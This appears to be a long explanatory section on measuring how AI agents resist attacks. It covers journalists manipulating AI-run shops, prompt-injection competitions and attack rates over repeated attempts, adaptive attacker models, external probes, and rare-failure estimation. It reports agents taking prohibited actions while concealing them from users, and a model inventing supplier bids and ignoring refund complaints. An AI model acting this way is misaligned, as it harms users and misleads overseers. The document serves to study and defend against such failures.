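The newsroom trial had no comparison shop with honest customers, so we can't tell how much of the loss the attacks caused. Andon Labs' later businesses show that an AI-run shop can lose money without being attacked. The company gave an agent called Luna $100,000 to open a store in San Francisco. About five months later, $60,000 was left and the store had few customers, according to an SFGate report quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) describes similar trouble at a café in Stockholm, which had made more than $5,700 in sales but had less than $5,000 of its original budget left.

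Comparing the two newsroom versions is also unfair to the second, because the journalists had already practised on the first for a week. The second version lost, but it may still have been considerably harder to fool than the first.

Nobody counted the failed attempts, so the trial gives no success rate for a single attempt. Long succeeded twice and Barry once, and each success made everything free, at least for a time. If the journalists made 30 serious attempts in total, Claudius resisted 90% of them, and if they made 3,000, it resisted 99.9%. Either way, the shop would have ended up giving away its stock. The trial is good evidence that a group of determined people could beat this agent within three weeks.

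### Later shops, real and simulated

Before a conference in June 2026, Andon Labs let about 25 journalists from *Fortune* test Vendo, a newer agent that was meant to buy supplies for attendees. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* that the journalists immediately tried to break it. Vendo refused to buy firearms, marijuana or edible insects. It also rejected a request backed by a forged letter that named senior *Fortune* staff and was written on the hotel's letterhead.

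The forged letter is the closest parallel to the board papers, and Vendo's refusal is encouraging. The other refusals are weaker evidence of progress, since Claudius had also turned down requests for sensitive goods in 2025. *Fortune*'s test was also much smaller than the *Journal*'s, and Lichtenberg doesn't mention anyone trying to get Vendo to give away its stock.

The number of requests caused Vendo more trouble than deception did. While handling dozens at once, it lost track of several orders and recorded items as bought when they were not. It then ordered everything the night before the conference, and the goods arrived just in time. An adversary might be able to cause the same confusion by flooding the agent with ordinary requests.

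Petersson told *Fortune* that after six months, the vending machine in Anthropic's office was doing so well that it had become a bit boring. He doubted humans could do much better after a year. The article gives no figures for this, and the people using that machine had long been used to it.

Simulations can supply the comparisons that Project Vend lacked. In *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), five language-model agents each managed 20 simulated vending machines for 180 days, and four did worse than a simple rule-based program. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) simulates a year of running online shops and removes chance from customers' behaviour and suppliers' decisions, so that differences in results come from the agents. Both benchmarks focus on running a business rather than resisting dishonest customers.

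A high balance in a simulation can also hide bad conduct. In Andon Labs' Vending-Bench, Claude Opus 5 reached a record average balance of $11,182 over a simulated year. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that it did so while inventing supplier bids and ignoring complaints that should have led to refunds. An agent that never gives refunds would be hard to cheat, but it would also deny honest customers the refunds they are owed. A test with hostile customers should therefore include honest ones and count how often the agent wrongly refuses them.

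*Language Model Agents Under Attack* (Zhang, 2025) reports a controlled test of customers seeking money they were not owed, using 100 scripted attacks on five models across ten kinds of customer service. The test scored only each model's first reply, so it could not show whether a model would give in later. Long needed more than 140 messages to get her first free goods, and Claudius at first called her forged board papers a fraud.

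## Prompt injection counted per attempt and per attacker

Tests of prompt injection count failed attempts, which nobody did for Claudius, so they show how an attacker's chances grow with repeated attempts. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants an instruction in something an AI agent will read, and the attack succeeds if the agent follows it. The injection is direct if the attacker talks to the agent, as the newsroom journalists did, and indirect if the instruction is in third-party material that the agent reads while working for somebody else, such as an email, a web page or a code file.

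The attack success rate is the share of single attempts that succeed. Success within k attempts is the chance that an attacker who may try k times succeeds at least once, so it is pass@k from the attacker's side. If every attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent,

success within k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

An agent that resists 99.5% of attempts has an attack success rate of 0.5%. By the formula, an attacker has a 7.2% chance of getting through at least once in 15 attempts and a 39.4% chance in 100.

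Here, a step is the agent's response to one attempt, and the outcome is whether the agent resists every attempt. Even a small chance of failure on each attempt makes a breach likely over enough attempts. An attacker can also focus on the tasks and wordings that the agent handles badly. Exploiting a failure takes little skill, because a leaked file or a completed payment is hard to reverse.

### Two public competitions

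*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a month-long competition run by Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems. In March and April 2025, almost 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 models, for prizes worth $171,800. Each of the 44 scenarios gave the agent simulated tools and prohibited an action, such as disclosing another patient's medical records. Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 succeeded. They got every model to take every prohibited action at least once.

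Dividing successes by attempts gives a success rate of about 3.4%. The paper's average is 12.7%, apparently because it divides by user sessions instead. By that measure, indirect attacks succeeded 27.1% of the time and direct attacks 5.7%.

The organisers then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and ran them against 19 models, some of which had not been in the competition. With one query per behaviour, the attacks broke 20% to 60% of behaviours, depending on the model. With 10 queries, they broke close to 100% for most models, and by 100 queries most models had failed on nearly every behaviour. Because all these attacks had already worked on some model, the rates apply to an attacker with a good collection of known attacks and are weak evidence of how often a newly written one would work.

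*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports the results of a later competition, which dealt only with indirect injection and had a stricter test for success. An attack counted as a success only if the agent carried out the harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, also gave its user no sign of it in its final message. The 464 participants chose freely among 13 models, whose names the organisers hid. They made 271,588 attempts in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded.

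| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | about 12,000 | about 19,600 |
| Attack success rate | 0.5% (lowest of 13) | 8.5% (highest of 13) |
| Scenarios breached at least once | 13 of 37 | 37 of 37 |

Excluding four scenarios from a trial round, Opus 4.5 resisted 99.5% of attempts, yet attackers succeeded in more than a third of the scenarios. If the 12,000 attempts had been evenly spread, each with a 0.5% chance of success, the formula would predict breaches in about 30 of the 37 scenarios. Attempts were not evenly spread, but the gap is large enough to suggest that some scenarios were much harder to breach than others.

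For every model, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, so the attackers did not run out of working attacks. Many of these successes may have exploited the same weakness, because the organisers removed only exact duplicates and a participant could slightly reword a working attack and score again. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that such reuse may explain why the counts for several models climbed faster for a while. One template, with small changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

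The low success rates mostly measure how hard it is to find a working attack. When the researchers reran a sample of 2,679 successful attacks, those that had beaten a Claude or GPT model worked on the same model again at least half the time. The 44 in the sample that had beaten Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5.

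An attacker can therefore find an attack that works before using it. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, the safety report published with the model, Anthropic points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without targeting anyone in particular. At a success rate of 0.5%, a thousand emails would lead to about five breaches. If the attacker had already found an email that works half the time, there would be about 500 breaches, though an email tuned to one inbox would probably work less well in others.

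### Repeated attempts in the system cards

System cards from 2026 give success rates for both one attempt and several, so they can be used to test the independence formula. Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 uses a benchmark developed from the second competition, with 28 new scenarios and a fixed set of 1,130 attacks chosen because they worked on several models. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and other companies' models through their public services, which may have their own safeguards.

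Gray Swan had earlier tested Opus 4.5 with up to 100 attempts, using attacks it classed as very strong, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

| Model | Success in one attempt | Attempts allowed | Predicted by the formula | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 37.6% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
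| Claude Opus 4.5 (very strong attacks) | 4.7% | 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (very strong attacks) | 4.7% | 100 | 99.2% | 63% |

The formula's prediction is too high every time, by more than rounding in the published rates can explain. This is probably because successes cluster in some scenarios, much as Gemini's wins in the xiangqi endgames did on some positions.

A simple example reproduces the figures for GPT-5.6 Sol. Suppose the model is vulnerable in 22% of scenarios, where each attempt has a 14% chance of succeeding, and immune in the rest. The attack success rate is then 0.22 × 0.14, or 3.1%, and the success rate within 15 attempts is 19.7%. Within 100 attempts it would reach only 22%, while the formula predicts 96%. Real scenarios surely vary more smoothly than this, as the results for Opus 4.5 suggest, since its breach rate kept rising between 10 and 100 attempts. But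 a developer cannot infer from a single-attempt rate how often a patient attacker will succeed.

Clustering lowers the chance of at least one breach, but not the average number of breaches. A thousand attempts at a 0.2% success rate lead to two breaches on average, whether they fall in the same scenario or different ones. A company that runs thousands of agents and can absorb an occasional loss may care most about the average, while someone guarding one secret needs to know the chance of any breach.

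Opus 5 did better than the other models in the comparison on both measures. Attackers breached GPT-5.6 Sol with one attempt more often (3.1%) than they breached Opus 5 with 15 (2.0%). Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 later became its most robust model on this benchmark. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

### The same model behind different interfaces

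Anthropic also runs tests in which the attacker gets a set number of attempts at each scenario. The cards report both the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of scenarios with at least one success. The February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 shows how much the results depend on what the agent is doing. The table covers models with extended reasoning and without additional safeguards.

| Model and task | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts | Scenarios breached, predicted | Scenarios breached, actual |
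|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, coding | 200 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a computer | 200 | 17.8% | 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6, web browser | 10 | 0.29% | 2.9% | 2.1% |
| Opus 4.5, web browser | 10 | 6.4% | 48.4% | 18.8% |
| Opus 5, coding | 200 | 0.56% | 67.5% | 32.5% |
| Opus 5, operating a computer | 200 | 0.54% | 66.1% | 7.1% |
| Opus 5, web browser | 10 | 3.7% | 31.4% | 8.5% |

Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in coding, but attacks succeeded in nearly four-fifths of scenarios when it operated a computer through the screen. An average over the three kinds of task would not describe any of them. The ranking of models can also change with the kind of task. Attacks on Claude Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, succeeded in 0.82% of attempts when it operated a computer and 29.7% in the browser. The rates for Opus 4.6 and Opus 5 are not directly comparable, because Anthropic changed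 its tests between the two system cards.

Successful attacks clustered most clearly when Opus 5 was operating a computer. The attacker made 2,800 attempts across 14 scenarios, and about 15 succeeded, all in one scenario, where the success rate was about 7.5%. An attacker who could choose the task would pick that scenario every time and, at that rate, would have about a 69% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 attempts. This risk from steering isn't visible in either published average (0.54% of attempts, 7.1% of scenarios). The weak scenario is also the one a developer could repair first.

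Some developers have not published enough to check for this. VentureBeat compared Anthropic's Opus 4.6 card with OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 and Google's for Gemini 3. The OpenAI and Google cards did not break down success rates by interface or show how those rates changed over repeated attempts.

### Fixed attacks and adaptive ones

A fixed test runs the same list of attacks against every model, while an adaptive attacker changes the attack to suit the defence. Fixed tests are easy to run and repeat, but a defence can do well on them just by blocking the attacks on the list.

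In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection or jailbreaks (attempts by users to get harmful answers). Most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Two of the defences add text to the prompt to keep the model focused on its user's request. A standard set of fixed attacks succeeded against these two as little as 1% of the time, while an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Participants in a contest with over 500 entrants also found 265 successful attacks on one of the two and 178 on the other.

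Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they were testing whether each defence could be beaten, not how much effort that would take. Their results therefore show that the reported near-zero rates were wrong as measures of worst-case safety, but not that an ordinary criminal could match the 90% success rate.

Anthropic had a similar experience with Opus 4.6. Its earlier automated attacker never succeeded against the model when it was operating a computer with extended reasoning, even with 200 attempts. Gray Swan then supplied a stronger attacker, which succeeded in 17.8% of single attempts against the same model, so the earlier 0% was due to the weakness of the first attacker.

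Jailbreak tests show the same pattern, but the size of the difference depends on what counts as an attempt. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 7,826 harmful requests. Fixed disguises, such as encoding the request, succeeded in 0.17% of attempts. An adaptive search, in which another model rewrote the request after each refusal, succeeded in 8.5%. Part of this fiftyfold difference comes from the counting. Franco tried six disguises on every request and counted each as a separate attempt, but counted a whole search over many versions of a request as one attempt. Per request, the disguises succeeded at most 1.0% of the time, so the adaptive search succeeded at least eight times as often. For Claude Fable 5, the same correction leaves a difference of at least 23 times.

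### Attackers that learn

The Go researchers had to train a new attacker to learn how well a defence worked, and developers of language models now do the same. In July 2026, OpenAI described GPT-Red, a model it trains to find prompt injections. GPT-Red and a varied group of defenders train against each other (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, *GPT-Red*, 2026). The attacker earns a reward when an attack works, and the defenders earn one when they resist and still finish their task. The training used about as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest training runs of that kind.

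GPT-Red found more successful attacks than human participants did on scenarios from Dziemian and colleagues' competition. It also found working attacks against every model in the GPT-5 series up to GPT-5.5 and against a real AI-run vending machine. OpenAI used it to train GPT-5.6 to resist such attacks.

Wallace and colleagues also tested whether learning between attempts helps the attacker. They gave the same attacking model a fixed number of queries, either as separate attempts or as a sequence in which it saw the result of each earlier attempt. The sequence succeeded more often, especially when the number of queries was large. So although clustering makes the formula for independent attempts overestimate the attacker's success, the formula can also underestimate it when the attacker learns from failures.

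OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance to GPT-Red's indirect attacks rose from 96.23% of queries to 99.79%, which means the attack success rate fell by a factor of 18, from 3.77% to 0.21%. This is a large improvement, but the model trained against attacks of this kind, and in Go the defenders also beat the attackers they had trained against. The rate is also an average over single queries. If successes were independent, an attacker with a 0.21% chance per attempt would have a 19% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. For jailbreaks, the same card uses a stricter measure, under which a defence succeeds only if it holds through every attempt.

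Another result is a reason for caution about tests that rely on one attacker. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, GPT-Red's indirect attacks succeeded slightly more often against Sol, the most capable GPT-5.6 model, than against Terra or Luna. The benchmark in Anthropic's card ranks the three models in the opposite order.

| Model | GPT-Red's indirect attacks, one attempt | Fixed benchmark, within 15 attempts |
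|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.32% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% |

If successes against Sol cluster more, comparing one attempt with 15 could explain part of the reversal. The tests also use different attacks and scenarios, and either difference could change the order. A buyer who saw only one column would choose a different model depending on which column it was.

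Even a trained attacker can fail for reasons unrelated to the defence. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained small attacking models, with 4 billion parameters, against GPT-5.6 Terra. Two existing training methods produced attackers that never succeeded in 560 test cases with ten attempts each, because they had no early successes to learn from. The remedy, as with KataGo's attackers, was to train against easier models first. An attacker that began with two such models went on to breach Terra in 18.3% of single attempts and in 45.0% of cases within ten attempts.

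Terra's results also show strong clustering, since ten independent attempts with an 18.3% success rate would have led to a breach in about 87% of cases. The attacker breached GPT-6 Luna, a model it had never trained against, within ten attempts in 47.3% of cases.

### What the attackers know

Contests and adaptive tests give attackers help that real attackers often lack. In the competition published in 2026, participants could read the agent's conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. A real attacker would usually have to guess what the user had asked for and which tools the agent had. Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their rates as an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability, not as estimates of how often real attacks succeed.

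Anthropic calls its own adaptive tests "deliberately permissive" for similar reasons. The attacker practises on the scenarios used in the test and gets many attempts at each. In a real attack, an outsider doesn't know the details of the target system, and repeated attempts make detection more likely.

These are good reasons not to read a contest's success rate as a forecast, but they are less convincing as evidence that real agents are safe. Many companies build agents on models that anyone can use, so an attacker can practise on a private copy of the set-up, where the target cannot detect failed attempts. The attacker would still have to guess its details, but attacks often carry over to other models and tasks, as the rerun attacks and the attacker trained on Terra both did.

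The competition also made the attackers' job harder in some ways. They had to succeed in one turn, so they couldn't build up a false story over many messages as Katherine Long did with Claudius. The requirement to hide the attack also excluded many attacks that did real harm. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but its final message met the contest's conditions in only about 53% of those cases, which gives the reported 8.5%. Opus 4.5's final message met the conditions in 24% of such cases, so it must have carried out the harmful action in about 2% of attempts, four times its published rate of 0.5%. The published rate is therefore not an upper bound on harm, even in a single turn, because a user who learns of a deleted database straight away has still lost it.

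Testing against a fixed set of attacks tends to overestimate a model's security, because the attacks predate the newest models and nobody has adapted them to the model under test. Anthropic says this about its own results and warns that fixed sets can give a false sense of security. It has also stopped reporting the benchmark from the 2025 competition, because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases. In 2025, ten queries from that benchmark were enough to break most models on nearly every behaviour. Some of the progress since then is surely real, but it is unclear from the scores alone how much reflects general resistance and how much reflects familiarity with old attacks.

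The direction of each error matters more than its size. A breach in a permissive test proves that a weakness exists, though it may be hard to exploit in practice, but if a system resists a fixed set of attacks, we learn only that those attacks fail. The permissive test is more useful for a developer deciding whether an agent may handle money or private files, provided the developer reports what the attacker knew and how many attempts it had. Fixed sets remain useful for checking that a new version has not become vulnerable to old attacks.

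### Safeguards outside the model

Much of the recent improvement comes from checks around the model. For Opus 4.5 in a browser, Anthropic reports that improved safeguards cut the success rate of single injection attempts from 8.0% to 1.4%. Its newer products use probes, which inspect incoming material for planted instructions before the model acts on it. Some also use a classifier that blocks dangerous actions the model tries to take.

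Probes do not always reduce both counts. In coding, they cut Opus 5's rate of successful attempts from 0.56% to 0.18% and its breached scenarios from 13 to 4 out of 40. With probes, Mythos 5's rate fell only from 0.45% to 0.41%, and its breached scenarios rose from 8 to 11. The increase is probably due to chance, but reporting only the attempt rate would have shown a small improvement.

With probes and the classifier together, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios with ten attempts each. Without either, the attacker succeeded in 11 of the scenarios. Anthropic says that an attack has to defeat both layers independently. That is plausible because they inspect different things, but an attack disguised as ordinary work might get past both. Multiplying the two failure rates would then underestimate the chance of a breach. Assuming independence also causes errors across repeated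 attempts, where it overestimates the chance of at least one success if successes cluster.

Bruce Schneier, who had called language models gullible, was more positive about these results. He writes in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that prompt injection is impossible to prevent in general but that developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases. A reader objected that the paper he cites for the impossibility is about jailbreaks, and that a future design might separate trusted instructions from other text. Current models process both as one stream. For these models, zero breaches in 1,290 attempts is a very good result, but it does not show that the true rate is zero.

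## Failures too rare to find by sampling

A test record with no failures, such as Claude Opus 5's in Anthropic's browser test, limits how high the failure rate can plausibly be if the trials are independent and resemble real use.

### The 3/n bound

If a system fails with probability p on each trial, it passes n independent trials in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

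(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug companies have to use this rule for side effects that no patient had in a drug's trials.

By the rule of three, 1,000 trials without a failure give a 95% upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate. A system that fails on average once in 1,000 runs has a 37% chance of passing all 1,000 trials, yet it would fail about 1,000 times in a million runs. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, warn that near-perfect benchmark scores can hide differences in failure rate. A tester needs about 3,000 trials without a failure to support a claim of 99.9% reliability, and about 300,000 to support one of 99.999%.

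For the 1,290 attempts that Opus 5 resisted, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.23% per attempt, but the attempts were not independent, because successful attacks cluster by scenario. Counting the 129 scenarios instead gives a bound of 3/129, so an attacker of the same kind might breach up to 2.3% of similar scenarios within ten attempts.

The bound limits the average failure rate over the conditions in the test, not the rate in the worst condition. After 1,000 clean trials, a system might still fail every time in 0.3% of conditions, and an adversary who could bring about one of them would always win. KataGo, for example, won 400 straight games against the original cyclic attacker, which implied a bound of 0.75% on that attacker's win rate. That bound was probably correct, but it didn't apply to the retrained attacker, which won 47% of its games.

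### Learning from weaker agents

In 2018, Uesato and colleagues looked for rare failures in two kinds of simulated agent. One drove a car around a track and failed if it hit a wall, and the other controlled a humanoid body and failed if it fell. The typical humanoid agent trained for fewer than 300,000 episodes and then fell about once in 110,000. A tester running random episodes would need about 330,000 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall, so testing would take more episodes than training did.

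The researchers instead reused their training records, because early versions of an agent fail much more than the final one, but often in related situations. They trained a neural network on these records to predict the risk of failure for each starting condition, which was either the shape of the track or the body's initial pose. To find a failure, they drew 1,000 random tracks or 10,000 random poses, ran the final agent only on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed.

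| Agent (median of five) | Episodes to a failure, random testing | Episodes to a failure, guided search | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |

The saving in time was smaller because the predictor also had to be trained. With that training included, the search was 27 times faster for driving and 61 times faster for the humanoid. The search depends only on which conditions the predictor ranks highest, so the predictor didn't need to estimate the size of each risk accurately. A simpler search, which replayed the starting poses that had caused falls in training, needed about 10,000 episodes to find a failure in the typical humanoid agent. It found no failures in one of the five agents, because that agent had learned to handle those poses but still had other weaknesses.

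The same humanoid agent fell once in 110,000 episodes when the ordinary test picked poses at random, and once in 33 when a search picked them. The search used only poses that the ordinary test could also have produced, so choosing among familiar conditions was enough to raise the failure rate by a factor of 3,100.

The rate of one in 33 does not measure how often the agent falls in ordinary use. To estimate that, the researchers used importance sampling, which tests risky conditions more often and then gives failures in them less weight. If condition x comes up with probability P(x) in ordinary use and the tester chooses it with probability Q(x), a failure there counts as P(x)/Q(x) of a failure.

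Suppose 1% of starting conditions are hard, but the tester uses them in 500 of 1,000 runs. To correct for this, the tester counts each failure in a hard condition as 0.01/0.5, or 0.02, and each failure in an easy condition as 0.99/0.5, or 1.98. If 40 hard runs and no easy runs fail, the estimated failure rate is 40 × 0.02/1,000, or 0.08%. If the tester had sampled conditions at their normal frequency, 1,000 runs would probably have contained one failure or none, too few for a useful estimate.

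Uesato and colleagues weighted each condition by the square root of its predicted risk, which gives the least noisy estimate if the predictions are exact. To get within a factor of three of the true failure rate 95% of the time, they needed 750 driving episodes instead of 11,000, and 15,000 humanoid episodes instead of 510,000. They also used the method to choose among 50 versions of a humanoid agent from different points in its training. In random testing, 36 of the 50 never failed, so the tester could not rank those 36. Using the guided estimates, they picked a version more than three times as reliable as the one picked by random testing. Reliability had risen and fallen during training, so the version they picked was not the last one.

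The method's estimate can be badly wrong if the final agent fails in ways its earlier versions did not. In the example, a single failure in an easy condition would add 1.98/1,000 to the estimate and more than triple it. If such failures exist but none occurs in the 500 easy runs, the estimate is too low. As a precaution, the researchers suggest running random tests in parallel, which at most doubles the amount of testing.

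### Outputs too rare to sample

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a simpler problem with much rarer events. They took three small language models that always output their most probable next token (a word or part of one) and asked how often a particular token would appear when the input was random text from one of eight exactly specified sources, such as random English words. They chose tokens with true probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, which they measured by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs. The estimation methods they tested could use only 65,536 runs of the model.

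One approach, importance sampling, searches for inputs that produce the token, then reweights them by how likely they were to arise at random. The other, activation extrapolation, records the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs and estimates how often they would reach the region that produces the token, so it doesn't need to find an input that does. The better version of activation extrapolation splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts, then combines every first part with every second part, so n real activations yield n² artificial ones. Both approaches did better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best.

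Wu and Hilton were still interested in activation extrapolation, because a search can fail even when the probability is easy to estimate. Their example is a cryptographic hash function. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output, yet the output's probability is easy to calculate by treating the function as random. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* similarly argues that the space of possible inputs may be too large to search thoroughly, so failing to find a catastrophic input can't justify confidence that there is none.

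A later test on the same benchmark was less favourable to importance sampling. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, reported that importance sampling often found no suitable input for the rarest tokens and returned an estimate of exactly zero. Wu and Hilton had corrected such zeros with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer would not know in practice.

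Parulekar and Liu's own method reaches the rare region in stages. For example, if one in ten of the remaining activations passes each of six successive thresholds, the estimate is one in a million. This method was usually the most accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more heavily, the method that recombines activations did better because it tends to overestimate, a bias that someone checking for a catastrophic failure may well prefer.

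All these results concern single tokens from very small models, and a developer could block a dangerous token. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) apply a related idea to larger models in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. They repeatedly shift sampling towards partly written answers that look more likely to end in the failure, and they report more efficient and reliable estimates than ordinary sampling gives.

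### Less safe versions of a language model

A chatbot's answers to the same prompt vary because the model picks each token partly at random. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, and sampled 10,000 answers to each request. The table shows four of the models.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer when the model always picks its most probable token | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
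|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Another model judged whether the answers were safe. If it wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, it would flag 63% of requests at least once when each request was answered 10,000 times. But it flagged only 17.9% of requests for Olmo, so most of the 74% it flagged for Llama probably did produce an unsafe answer, unless the judge makes more mistakes on Llama's answers.

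Sampling 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of computation. Angell and colleagues instead altered each model's internal activations to make it less safe, sampled from the altered version, and weighted each harmful answer down by how much less likely the original model was to write it. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000.

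In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri (2026) blended the original model's token predictions with those of a less safe version in varying proportions, and measured the failure rate where failures were common. The logarithm of the rate fell roughly in a straight line as the blend approached the original model, so extending the line gives an estimate of the original model's failure rate. For example, if shifting the blend towards the original model cuts the rate from 10% to 1%, the line predicts that another shift of the same size will cut it to 0.1%. The method needed 30 times fewer samples to distinguish prompts that got at least one harmful answer in 100,000 samples from prompts that got none, but its estimates of individual rates were not necessarily accurate.

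A reader's comment on their post gives an example of how this can fail. Suppose the original model calls a user a "buffoon" once in 100,000 answers and a "numbskull" once in a million, while the less safe version's only insult is "numbskull". The line then predicts one insult in a million answers, but the true rate is 11 in a million.

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, tested this kind of extrapolation on insecure code. They had trained a model to avoid one security mistake and wanted to know whether the training had worked. Two thousand samples typically contained no mistakes either before or after the training, so the 3/n bound was 0.15% for both versions and could not distinguish them. Their method reverses the change that training made to the model's token probabilities, and continues past the original model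 until mistakes are common. It then uses one batch of about 1,000 answers to estimate how fast the rate of mistakes changes, and extrapolates back. In 37 of 41 cases, the estimate was within a factor of three of the rate found by direct counting.

They also applied importance sampling to the same batches. In one case, the true rate was about 1.2 in 10,000. Extrapolation gave 1.3 times that rate, but importance sampling was almost 80 times too low, because the less safe model had produced none of the faulty programs that the real one wrote. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes the same danger, that if the less safe model rarely produces an important kind of failure, the few examples that do appear get very large weights, or the estimate collapses. Where the less safe model produced nearly all the same faulty programs, importance sampling was usually more accurate,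 and extrapolation was once five times too high. Using both is a sensible check, but a large disagreement does not show which estimate is wrong.

### Forecasts from the worst queries

The methods for fixed prompts estimate the risk of one query at a time, but a deployed model receives a huge variety of queries. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast how bad the worst of them will be. Their method works as follows:

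1. Draw a sample of queries, say 1,000, from the same source as the queries expected in deployment.
2. For each query, estimate the probability p that a single answer shows the unwanted behaviour.
3. Convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
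5. Extend the line to a share of one in n, which gives the forecast for the worst of n queries.

The line comes from extreme-value theory, which describes the largest values in a big sample. For many distributions, these values follow one of three standard patterns, and Jones and colleagues assume the pattern in which these scores form a straight line.

Two points are enough to show how the forecast works. Suppose one query in 100 has a failure probability of at least one in a million (10^−6), and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least one in 10,000 (10^−4). With ten times as many queries, the exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. A straight line in the scores means that the exponent keeps shrinking by a third of its current value with each further tenfold increase in queries.

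| Number of queries | Exponent | Forecast failure probability of the worst query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | about 1 in 60 |

A test that sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 queries would almost certainly find no failures, yet a deployment of 100,000 queries is forecast to include one query that fails about once in 60 answers. The same line also gives a forecast of the chance that at least one answer fails when every query gets one answer. This is like the chance of at least one success in k attempts, except that each attempt has its own probability.

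Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. If the 72% and the 1.7 cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

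Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out other harmful answers. In a smaller test that sampled full answers, the forecasts were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average. In 75% of cases, they also correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* shows that the method typically forecasts too much risk, which is the safer error, but can forecast too little when the sample misses a rare group of very risky queries. If one query in 5,000 always causes a failure, a sample of 1,000 has an 82% chance of containing none of them, and the queries it does contain may give no hint of the failure. A deployment of 100,000 queries would include about 20 of these failure-causing queries.

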